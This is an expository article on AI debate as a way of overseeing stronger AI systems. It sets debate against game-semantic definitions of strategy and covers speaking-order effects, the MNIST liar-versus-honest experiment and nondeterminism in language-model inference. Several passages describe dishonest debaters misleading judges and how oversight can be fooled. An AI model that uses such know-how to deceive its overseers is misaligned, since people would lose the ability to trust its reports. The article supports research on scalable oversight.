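# Formal properties of AI debate judged by humans

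## The debate game and the formal definition of a strategy

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei developed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. One debater, Alice, defends the first answer, and the other, Bob, disputes it.

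Game semantics, a branch of logic and theoretical computer science, also treats dialogue as a game. One player is a program or a proof, and the other is whatever might question or use it. The program's behaviour is its strategy, and the exact definition of a strategy sets conditions that a way of playing must meet. Researchers on AI debate instead take their notion of strategy from game theory, which is concerned with who wins and how rational players behave. *Grounding Game Semantics in Categorical Algebra* (Koenig, 2022) explains that game semantics is mainly concerned with the structure of the interaction, and some of its games have no winner.

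No published work appears to check AI debate against the game-semantic conditions one by one, so a comparison has to start from the two fields' separate definitions. Among the closest works, *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) uses logical formulas to test whether the proponent of an argument can counter everything an opponent puts forward, but it studies disputes in argumentation theory. Another, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, is a page in Reservoir, the package index of the proof language Lean. It describes a computer-checked proof that an AI debate protocol is complete (true claims win with high probability against any opponent) and sound (false claims lose with high probability against an honest opponent). The proof does not address the game-semantic conditions.

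### The supervision problem and the game of 2018

A common way to train an AI system on a vague task is to have a person rate what it does. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much help that person needs. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image, and the system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can still rate, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, and the person may need help to see that too. The same problem can arise with each further criticism.

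Debate lets this chain run until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess unaided. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. More recently, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* presents debate as a potential solution to "scalable oversight", the problem of rewarding superhuman systems correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what the systems do. It also sets out a research agenda for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

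The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum.

The judge follows an instruction written in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The protocol of a debate is its full set of rules, which cover who may speak when, what a debater may say, when the debate ends and how the judge reaches a verdict.

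Irving and colleagues' main example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third, but each time a relevant fact was still missing. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a very large tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move.

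All this rests on their hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier for a debater than lying successfully. Only experiments can show whether the hypothesis holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that at equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The debates would then be needed only in training, and afterwards a user could stop at step 2 and take the answer.

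Later papers kept this frame and made it more exact. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game played move by move, with a set of legal arguments at each point, a rule for ending and opposite payoffs for the two sides. They suggest treating the judge as a parameter that fixes those rules and payoffs rather than as a third player. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a strategy as any oracle Turing machine, an idealised program that can put single questions to a black box, the oracle, which answers as the human judge would. The first player's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier, the formal stand-in for the judge, rules in its favour. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a protocol as two sets of permitted strategies and a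 verification procedure. The zero-sum reading is still the usual one, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it standard.

### Plays, positions and strategies

A move is one statement by one debater. A play is a sequence of moves that the protocol allows, finished or not. A position is the play so far, seen as the situation in which someone must move next. In the model of Kovařík and Carey, the protocol assigns to every position the set of arguments that may come next. With that assignment, one can build every play by starting from the question and the answers and adding one legal move at a time. The positions form a tree because every initial part of a position is also a position, a property that *Winning Criteria for Open Games* (2026) states.

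A strategy is a rule that fixes a debater's move at each position the debater can reach. A single play can't specify the whole rule, because it shows the debater's responses to only one sequence of the opponent's moves. Game semantics therefore represents a strategy as the set of all plays the rule allows. In *Innocent game semantics*, Harmer (2006) compares this set to a "crib book" in which a player looks up what to do next.

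Some of these conditions apply to plays and others to strategies, and they are checked differently. Alternation is a condition on plays. It requires the two sides to take turns, each seeing the other's last move. Many games don't require it, and *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, 2016) introduces it as an extra requirement that games often obey. Determinism requires a strategy to have at most one reply at any position. Showing that a debater violates it takes two plays that are identical up to some point and then differ at a move by that debater, so a single transcript, the written record of one play, can never establish that a debater is deterministic. Receptivity requires a strategy to allow for every legal move of the opponent, and checking it means comparing the strategy with the rules of the game. Prefix-closure requires every initial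 part of a play in a set to be in the set as well. It applies both to the set of all legal plays and to each strategy.

Abramsky and Jagadeesan (2013), in *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic*, a report whose first version dates from 1992, put these conditions into one definition. They name the two sides Player and Opponent. A game consists of a set of moves, a label on each move to show whose it is, a non-empty prefix-closed set of finite alternating sequences (the legal plays), and a list of the infinite plays that Player wins. A strategy for Player is then a non-empty prefix-closed set σ of legal plays with three further properties:

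- Every non-empty play in σ begins with a move by Opponent.
- If Player is to move at s, and σ contains both s followed by a and s followed by b, then a and b are the same move.
- If s is in σ, Opponent is to move at s, and a is a legal move there, then σ also contains s followed by a.

The second property, determinism, means that the set contains at most one continuation where Player moves. The third, receptivity, means that it contains every continuation where Opponent moves. Alternation is not listed because the definition of a legal play already includes it.

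Swapping the roles in the second and third properties gives a strategy for Opponent, which Abramsky and Jagadeesan call a counter-strategy. A strategy and a counter-strategy together produce exactly one play. A strategy is winning if it beats all counter-strategies, which is a much stronger demand than beating the opponents one happens to meet. Coquand (2026), in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, recounts an example from Sergei Soloviev in which the weaker demand leads to error. One side claims that there is a number x for which f(x) is at least as large as every number y, where f is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The claim is false, since for any x there is a y larger than f(x). But suppose the claimant may revise x after each refutation, and the other side can only give replies that it can compute by primitive recursion, a limited class of methods.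 The claimant then tries 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because f outgrows everything the other side can compute, eventually a reply y is no larger than f(x), and the claimant wins with a false claim. Coquand comments that a player with more computing resources can lead a weaker one to believe a false statement.

### A game with four complete plays

The definition is easier to grasp on a debate with one statement from each side. Irving and colleagues use a debate of this length in their own analysis. Alice chooses a statement x, Bob chooses a reply y, and the judge's verdict is a function H(q, x, y) that equals 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Alice can force a win exactly when some x exists such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for all y. (Longer debates add further layers of "some" and "all", which is how they arrive at their theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a moderate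 amount of memory.)

Suppose that Alice may say x1 or x2, that Bob may reply y1 or y2, and that the judge would rule as follows:

| | Bob replies y1 | Bob replies y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says x1 | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Alice says x2 | Alice wins | Bob wins |

The question q is the opening move. Neither debater makes it, but from Alice's perspective it is Opponent's move because it comes from outside. "Opponent" therefore refers first to the questioner and then to Bob. The game has eight positions: the empty play, q, two plays of two moves, and four complete plays of three moves.

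Alice should say x1. As a set of plays, her winning strategy is

{empty, q, q x1, q x1 y1, q x1 y2}.

The set contains every initial part of each of its plays. After q, where Alice moves, it has one continuation. After q x1, where Bob moves, it has both of his replies, and Alice wins either way. The game is therefore determined, meaning that one side has a strategy that wins against every reply.

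Small changes to the set spoil it. To break determinism, add q x2 together with Bob's two replies to it. The set now holds all eight positions and gives Alice two moves after q. It is still prefix-closed and receptive, but it no longer settles what she will say, and one of its plays, q x2 y2, is a loss. (If one added q x2 alone, receptivity would fail as well, because Bob's replies to it would be missing.)

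Deleting q x1 from the original set leaves {empty, q, q x1 y1, q x1 y2}, which is not prefix-closed. It contains Bob's replies to x1 but not the play in which Alice states x1. The set is still deterministic, but only because no play in it ends with a move by Alice, so no two such moves can conflict.

Deleting q x1 y2 instead breaks receptivity, because the remaining set {empty, q, q x1, q x1 y1} provides for only one of Bob's two legal replies. This omission is harmless, since Alice also wins after y2. But without receptivity, a strategy can also leave out replies that defeat it, and so look better than it is. For example, the set {empty, q, q x2, q x2 y1} contains one complete play, which Alice wins. Anyone who looked only at the plays in the set would think x2 was a winning statement, although it loses to y2.

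The definition allows Alice to hear the question and say nothing. This strategy, the set {empty, q}, meets every condition because determinism allows at most one reply but does not require one. Alice's three strategies in this game are therefore x1, x2 and silence. Churchill, Laird and McCusker (2013), in *Imperative Programs as Proofs via Game Semantics*, rule out silence with a separate condition. They call a strategy total if it has an answer to every legal move by Opponent. In a debate of fixed length, this condition can apply only while the protocol still gives the debater a turn. After q x1 y1, for example, Alice has no answer because the debate is over.

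The scoring rule also has to change. For Abramsky and Jagadeesan, the player whose turn it is when a finite play ends loses. Under that rule Alice would lose all four complete plays here, because Bob speaks last. A debate needs a separate list of the plays that each side wins. *Winning Criteria for Open Games* takes this approach, defining a game as a tree of positions together with a set of winning plays. In AI debate the judge supplies the list, so it includes the judge's errors.

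From Bob's side the same debate looks a little different. He is now Player, and both the question and Alice's statement come to him from outside. Counted separately, they would be two Opponent moves in a row, which alternation forbids. So q x counts as one opening move, and Bob's game has two possible openings, q x1 and q x2. A strategy for him has to provide for both. One that always answers y2 is

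{empty, q x1, q x2, q x1 y2, q x2 y2}.

If Bob never stays silent, he has four strategies, because he can reply in two ways to each of Alice's two openings. None of them wins against both openings, because he loses after x1 whatever he says. The most he can do is plan to reply y2 if Alice makes the mistake of saying x2.

### Other ways to write a strategy down

Some definitions in game semantics record fewer plays. Harmer keeps only the empty play and the plays that end with a move by Player. When Opponent starts, these are the plays of even length. Churchill and colleagues do the same for games that Opponent starts. In this notation Alice's winning strategy becomes {empty, q x1}. To express determinism, Harmer requires the set to contain the longest common beginning of any two of its plays. That beginning is then either empty or ends with a Player move, so two plays can first differ only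 at an Opponent move.

The shorter notation lists Opponent's latest move only after Player has answered it, so it has no clause for receptivity. This is convenient for programs, but in a debate where Bob has the last word, it omits the moves on which the verdict depends. For example, {empty, q x1} does not show whether Alice has accounted for y2. Abramsky and Jagadeesan's longer notation therefore suits debate better.

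A strategy can also be defined as a function that takes a position where Player is to move and returns a move for Player. The function is partial, meaning that it may be undefined for some positions. Abramsky and Jagadeesan mention this as the usual definition, but prefer sets because they make it simpler to combine strategies. Alice's function has a single entry, which sends q to x1, or no entries if she stays silent. The definition needs no separate clause for determinism, because a function never gives two values for one input. *Inferentialist Game Semantics* (2026) uses a variant in which the function returns a sequence of moves, possibly empty, for each play that ends with a move by Opponent.

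This form is also the closest to what a programmer would write. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) publishes the code for the computer-checked proof. In that code, Alice is a function that takes the record so far and returns a probability for the next step. Bob is a function that takes the same record plus her probability and either accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the protocol draws the next step at random with that probability. If he rejects, the verifier decides and the debate ends. Both functions may also make random choices, so the same position can lead to different replies, whereas in Abramsky and Jagadeesan's definition a position fixes a single reply.

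### Where the conditions come from

Game semantics models programs and proofs as dialogues. It imposes these conditions so that strategies can be composed, meaning that two strategies can be connected to form a third. AI debate was not designed to meet the conditions.

The modern form of the field dates from the early 1990s, when, according to Harmer, researchers wanted an exact mathematical model of a small functional programming language called PCF. Parts of a program call other parts, so a model of programs has to describe what happens in a call. Suppose one strategy answers questions of type B by asking questions of type A, and a second answers questions of type C by asking questions of type B. When the two are composed, each treats the other's moves in B as moves by Opponent. Everything that happened in B is then deleted, which leaves a dialogue about A and C. Harmer calls this procedure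 "parallel composition plus hiding".

Abramsky and Jagadeesan show that the composite of two winning strategies is again a winning strategy, with prefix-closure as the first thing to verify. Harmer proves that composition preserves determinism, but also that nondeterministic strategies compose, so determinism is less essential than its place in the definition suggests. Receptivity matters for the copycat strategy, which repeats in one game what Opponent has just done in another. Abramsky and Jagadeesan illustrate copycat with a chess player who faces Karpov on one board and Kasparov on the other, plays white against one and black against the other, and copies each champion's moves to the other board. Composing any strategy with copycat should leave it unchanged. According to *Concurrent Games over Relational Structures* (2024), receptivity and a further condition on the order of moves are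 precisely what guarantee this in games where moves need not alternate. Castellan and colleagues note that without such conditions, a would-be strategy may "impose unreasonable constraints on Opponent".

One attempt to bring the two traditions together, *The game semantics of game theory* (2019), recasts the games of game theory as systems that interact with an environment, so that they too can be composed. The traditions also share the word "debate", which Coquand uses for the exchange between a proof and a counter-proof. In his debates, both sides may change their minds and resume from an earlier point. In the game of Irving and colleagues, a debater that proposes Alaska as a vacation destination and switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because the opponent's answer, Bali, was good enough against Alaska. Their rules are designed to draw a reliable verdict from a judge, and they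 do not require that a debater's strategy can be connected to another and reused.

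## Alternation and the order of speaking

*Disentangling Parallelism and Interference in Game Semantics* (Castellan and Clairambault, 2024) requires the two sides to alternate and Opponent to start, so Player moves after an odd number of moves and Opponent after an even number.

Turns matter in a debate because they let each speaker respond to what the other has said. If Alice hands the judge a sealed note and Bob then speaks, they have taken turns, but the debate does not fully alternate because Bob cannot reply to what she wrote.

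### Which debates alternate

In the original game, the debaters take turns speaking, and in its holiday example they also give their answers in turn. Irving and colleagues argue that if the judge can rank any two destinations, two moves are enough to find the best one. Bob answers after hearing Alice and wins if he names somewhere better, so Alice can win only by opening with the best destination.

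A debate about where to travel would work almost as well if neither debater heard the other, because the best destination beats every alternative. A refutation, however, has to respond to a particular claim. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie below a given limit. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. At each stage, Bob's choice depends on the figures Alice has just given.

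Irving and colleagues also consider simultaneous statements, where both debaters speak at each step having seen only the earlier steps. Bob can still refute Alice, but only in the next step. Neither can answer the other's last statement, so both can end with an unchallenged claim, whereas only the last speaker can do this when debaters take turns.

From each debater's point of view, such a debate still alternates. Alice speaks, hears Bob, then speaks and hears him again. Bob's record follows the same pattern but puts his statement before hers, so the two debaters have strategies for two different games. Combining these into one game requires writing down one statement first, say Alice's, and then allowing Bob only strategies that give the same reply whatever she said.

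Some branches of game semantics drop alternation instead. Melliès and Mimram (2007), in *Asynchronous games*, give the example of a program that computes whether two values are both true. It can ask for the values in either order, or for both at the same time, which takes two moves in a row. Melliès and Mimram treat two plays as equivalent if they differ only in the order of independent moves, and simultaneous statements in a debate are independent in this way. Dropping alternation also affects other conditions. The 2021 version of *Disentangling Parallelism and Interference in Game Semantics* drops determinism as well, because the order of parallel moves in a play depends on how the system schedules them.

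*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines debate with simultaneous messages. In each round, both debaters send a message computed from the question and the messages of earlier rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that this also covers turn-taking, if the debaters alternate in sending empty messages. For example, Alice makes a statement in round one while Bob sends an empty message, and Bob replies to it in round two while Alice sends an empty message. Six statements then take six rounds instead of three, and deleting the empty messages leaves an alternating debate. The protocol must enforce the silences, for example by having the verifier rule against a debater who speaks out of turn.

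Other formats let the judge speak. In the "interactive debate" of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge may ask clarifying questions after each round. The play then has three parties, but alternation is defined for two. One can restore alternation from Alice's side by treating Bob's statement and the judge's question as a single move by Opponent. But this makes Bob and the judge one opponent, so a winning strategy for Alice would have to succeed whatever the judge asked, even if he were trying to help Bob.

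This problem is avoidable if the transcript completely determines the judge's questions. The questions are then part of the protocol, which fits Kovařík and Carey's suggestion to treat the judge as a parameter. But a human judge might ask different questions after the same transcript. The questions then act more like chance events, and Alice can at best have a high probability of winning.

Consultancy has only two parties, an AI system and a judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the AI argues for an answer, the judge asks probing questions, and the judge decides after a fixed number of rounds. Arguments and questions alternate strictly, but the judge is not trying to win, and no rival has an incentive to expose a false argument. Alternation cannot make up for this, and the paper found that judges were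 less accurate with consultancy than with debate on all its tasks.

### A game that depends only on the order

A small example shows what the debaters lose when they cannot hear each other. Alice and Bob each say "yes" or "no". Alice wins if the statements match, and Bob wins if they differ.

| | Bob says "yes" | Bob says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "yes" | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Alice says "no" | Bob wins | Alice wins |

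When Alice and Bob speak in turns, the second speaker always wins. Bob wins by contradicting Alice if she starts, and Alice wins by repeating what Bob said if he starts. The game is therefore determined in either order.

When Alice starts, Bob has four strategies that never leave him silent: always say "yes", always say "no", repeat Alice, or contradict her. Only contradicting her wins against both of her possible statements. If they speak simultaneously, Bob has not heard Alice's statement, so he can only choose "yes" or "no", and each loses to one of her statements. Alice is in the same position, so neither side has a sure win and the game is no longer determined.

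Alice and Bob do best by choosing "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If Alice says "yes" with probability p, she wins with probability p when Bob says "yes" and 1 − p when he says "no". She can guarantee herself only the smaller of these two probabilities, which is largest when p is one half. The same calculation holds for Bob, so the value of the game is one half.

A value of one half is the worst possible for supervision. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires the verifier to accept true claims with probability above one half (completeness) and false claims with probability below one half (soundness). If the outcome of a debate depended on an exchange like this one and the debaters spoke simultaneously, each would win with probability one half. If they took turns, the verdict would be certain but would depend only on who spoke last.

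### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues measured the effect of order in a game where the truth plays a part, unlike in this small game. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge and reveal a few of its pixels one at a time.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, before the debates to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-zero pixels, which are the pixels in the written strokes. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. They did not train it further during the debates.

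One debater honestly argues for the true digit, while the other has to lie. They take turns revealing one non-zero pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. They cannot falsify a pixel, but the liar can pick pixels that mislead. The judge then receives a grid with the revealed pixels and gives each digit a score.

Irving and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In one, each debater commits to a digit in advance, and the judge compares only the scores of those two digits. In the other, the liar does not have to name a digit, and wins whenever the judge's highest-scoring digit is wrong.

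Both debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with a trained model. The search estimates the value of a move by trying out many continuations. It tried 10,000 for each choice, and the judge evaluated the final position of each, so the debaters could in effect consult the judge as often as they liked before moving. The experiment therefore approximates very strong play, without the errors that trained debaters would make on unfamiliar images.

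To model a label fixed in advance, Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for every false digit. The liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. Since the search is partly random, this gave the liar nine chances of a lucky result, so they averaged three games for each lie. (Without the averaging, the honest side's win rate would have been 87.7% instead of 88.9% with six pixels, and 83.8% instead of 85.2% with four.) The honest side won as follows:

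| Pixels revealed | Who starts | Honest wins, label not fixed | Honest wins, label fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest side | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest side | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In every case, the honest side won more often when the liar started. When the liar's label was not fixed, moving second raised the honest side's win rate by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. Fixing the label, which prevents the liar from adapting the lie to the pixels already shown, reduced this advantage to about 3 points. The honest side did worst in four-pixel games that it started and in which the liar's label was not fixed. It won 51.0% of these, only slightly more than the 48.2% accuracy that the judge reached with random pixels.

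Irving and colleagues explain the advantage by strategy stealing. The judge sees which pixels the debaters have revealed, but not who revealed them or in what order. Suppose that the honest side has a winning strategy when it starts. It can then also win when the liar starts:

1. The liar reveals a pixel, L1.
2. The honest side ignores L1 and reveals P1, the pixel with which it would have started.
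3. It now treats L1 as if it were the liar's reply to P1.
4. The liar reveals another pixel, L2. The honest side ignores L2 and reveals P2, the pixel its strategy prescribes after P1 and L1.
5. The two sides continue in this way until the pixels run out.

At the end, the judge sees the same pixels as in a game that the honest side started and won, so he gives the same verdict. If the liar has already revealed the pixel the honest side wants, the honest side reveals any other pixel and treats it as the liar's reply. This is safe because a winning strategy beats every reply. The liar can steal strategies in the same way, so with perfect play neither side is worse off for moving second.

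The argument depends on a judge who ignores order and on two sides that can make the same moves, so it doesn't apply to debates in natural language. A person reads a transcript from beginning to end, and the meaning of a statement such as "that is false" depends on the claim before it. For debate in general, Irving and colleagues leave open whether the first or the second speaker has the advantage.

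### Order effects with language models

Experiments with language models have found advantages both for speaking first and for speaking last. GPT-3.5, now an old model, favoured the side that spoke last when it served as judge in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024). Human judges favoured the side that spoke first in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026).

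Liu and colleagues had language models debate who was guilty in a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides alternated over six turns, each giving an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect. They chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In most debates, Liu and colleagues had added rhetorical tricks to one side. The gap was larger in the debates without these tricks, at 75% against 32%, but only 72 people judged them.

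These figures probably overstate how much is known about order. The experiment used only four stories, and Liu and colleagues never swapped the order of speakers within a story, so the true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed greatly in difficulty, with accuracy ranging from 29% to 72%. If the true side spoke first in the easier stories, part of the gap comes from their difficulty rather than the order.

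Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, swapped the speaking order while keeping the models and questions the same. They studied multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. This format has no judge and is not zero-sum, so it bears only indirectly on judged debates. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, and the three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds. They tested ten such combinations on about 800 multiple-choice questions.

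The strong model had more influence when it spoke first. On questions where the strong and the weak model had given different answers on their own and the group then settled on one of the two, the group adopted the strong model's answer 79.84% of the time when the strong model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. The order had a much smaller effect on accuracy. The groups answered 68.78% of all questions correctly with the strong model first and 66.43% with it last.

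An early advantage can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports on discussions between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, in all six possible orders. All three agents tended to take more right-leaning positions in the opening rounds when the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning positions when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their positions were much the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started.

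An order effect can arise because an early speaker changes what the others say, or because a reader gives more weight to text in a certain position. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues that isolates the second cause. Zhang and colleagues took opinions that models had written independently and rearranged them in the text that the models read next. The later opinions had more influence. The two results are compatible, since speaking first can shape a discussion even if readers attend most to what they read last. Kenton and colleagues found little effect in one simple case of placement, where judge models were about equally accurate when the experimenters used both orders of the two answers.

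### Remedies

Irving and colleagues propose three remedies in case order turns out to matter. One is to have the debaters speak simultaneously, so that neither gains an advantage from hearing the other. Irving and colleagues warn, however, that this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. In the matching game, for example, simultaneous speech turns a sure win for one side into an even chance for each. It also doesn't fully remove the effect of order, because one statement still has to come first in the transcript.

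Another remedy is to hold two debates with the order swapped and have the judge decide who did better overall. This keeps alternation and gives each debater the chance to reply. In the matching game each debater would win once, so the judge would at least learn that the order had decided both debates. But the judge has to read twice as much. Of the three remedies, this one damages the structure of the game least, and experimenters can use it even where it would be impractical in regular training. The mean rows in the MNIST table average over the two orders in this way.

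The last proposal comes from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points, called komi, to offset the disadvantage of moving second. A debate judge could give the disadvantaged speaker extra points in the same way, but only if the judge scores the debate, and Irving and colleagues are unsure how to ask people for scores. They add that win-or-lose verdicts could work instead if they are noisy enough, because a small advantage then shifts the probability of winning without deciding the result.

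The right number of points would also be hard to find. In the MNIST game the first player needs the compensation, and fixing the label in advance shrinks that player's disadvantage from 14 or more percentage points to about 3. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues appear to have favoured the first speaker, so the second would need the compensation. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the strong model lost influence by speaking last, and how much it lost depended on how much stronger it was than the others. Compensation that suits one protocol, judge and pair of debaters may therefore be wrong for another.

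Xu and colleagues instead tried to change the disadvantaged speaker's behaviour. When they instructed the strong model to be less agreeable, its influence when it spoke last rose by 9.55 percentage points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.64. This recovered a little under half of the lost influence and most of the lost accuracy. The instruction is less likely to help in a zero-sum debate, where a debater gains nothing by agreeing with its opponent.

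## Determinism and sampled replies

Determinism restricts what a debater can say once alternation has fixed whose turn it is. A deterministic strategy allows at most one reply at any position, whereas a debater built on a language model usually has many possible replies.

A language model writes a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a decoder then selects the next token, often by drawing from these probabilities with a pseudo-random number generator. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small early difference can lead to a different statement.

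A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, which raises the more likely token's probability to 0.988. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

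Game theory has separate names for fixed and random ways of playing:

- A pure strategy fixes one move at every position where the player has to move.
- A mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random before the game and follows it to the end.
- A behavioural strategy gives each legal move a probability at every position, and makes a fresh draw whenever the player has to move.

Pure strategies are the deterministic strategies of Abramsky and Jagadeesan, except that a pure strategy never stays silent. A debater whose replies are sampled plays a behavioural strategy. In the game with four complete plays, suppose Alice says x1 with probability 0.9 and x2 with probability 0.1. Her strategy is not deterministic, because she has two possible replies to the question. If Bob answers x2 with y2, she wins 90% of debates, although she could win all of them by always saying x1.

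Mixed and behavioural strategies differ once Alice speaks twice. Suppose she chooses between two statements each time, and Bob has two possible replies in between. A pure strategy fixes her opening and her response to each of Bob's replies, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies (ignoring positions that her own opening rules out). A mixed strategy spreads probability over these eight, while a behavioural strategy specifies one probability for each of the five positions where she might speak.

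In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player who remembers everything it has seen and done. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that gives each play the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the opponent does. Suppose Alice tosses one coin before the debate and lets it decide both of her statements. By her second turn, her first statement is on the transcript and already reflects how the coin fell, so she can reproduce the link between the two statements with a fresh draw whose probabilities depend on the first. Debaters normally reread the whole transcript before they speak, so Kuhn's result applies to them.

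Small amounts of randomness add up over a debate. If a debate has six statements and the most likely statement at every position has a probability of 0.9, the transcript made up entirely of most likely statements has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. It is still by far the most common transcript, but 47% of runs produce a different one. Two runs of the same debate produce the same transcript 28% to 30% of the time.

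A probability of 0.9 for a whole statement is also generous. A statement of 100 tokens reaches it only if the likeliest token has a probability of about 0.999 at every step. At 0.99 per token, the most likely wording of the statement appears in 37% of runs, and the most likely wording of all six statements in about 0.2%. (These figures count every change of wording as a different move, which is stricter than a judge would be.)

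### Four sources of randomness

Sampling is the most obvious reason two runs differ, but they can also differ at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

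The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If the two best tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap their ranking. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

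Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects results. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one pair of runs, "know" and "have" were the two most likely words at the same position. The probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in the first run, and 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in the second.

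The effect was largest for models that reason at length before they answer. On a set of 30 mathematics competition problems, the accuracy of one such model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000 tokens. For a comparable model that answers directly, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.71 points. These runs used a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on these problems practically vanished.

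Batching rarely changes individual tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's token choices when it processed an input alone and in a batch of 32. The highest-scoring token differed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were almost equal. It never differed when they repeated a run under identical conditions. But a single changed token alters the text, and in another of their tests 53.8% of generated texts differed between the two batch sizes. Training the model to separate its top two scores more widely reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

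The effect of batch size on a model's scores can disappear by accident at some input lengths. With inputs of 512 tokens, one model gave identical scores at every batch size tested, but with inputs of 384 tokens, about half of its scores shifted at two of the three batch sizes. In a debate, the input grows with every statement, so a debater that passes a test for determinism at one length may fail it at the next turn.

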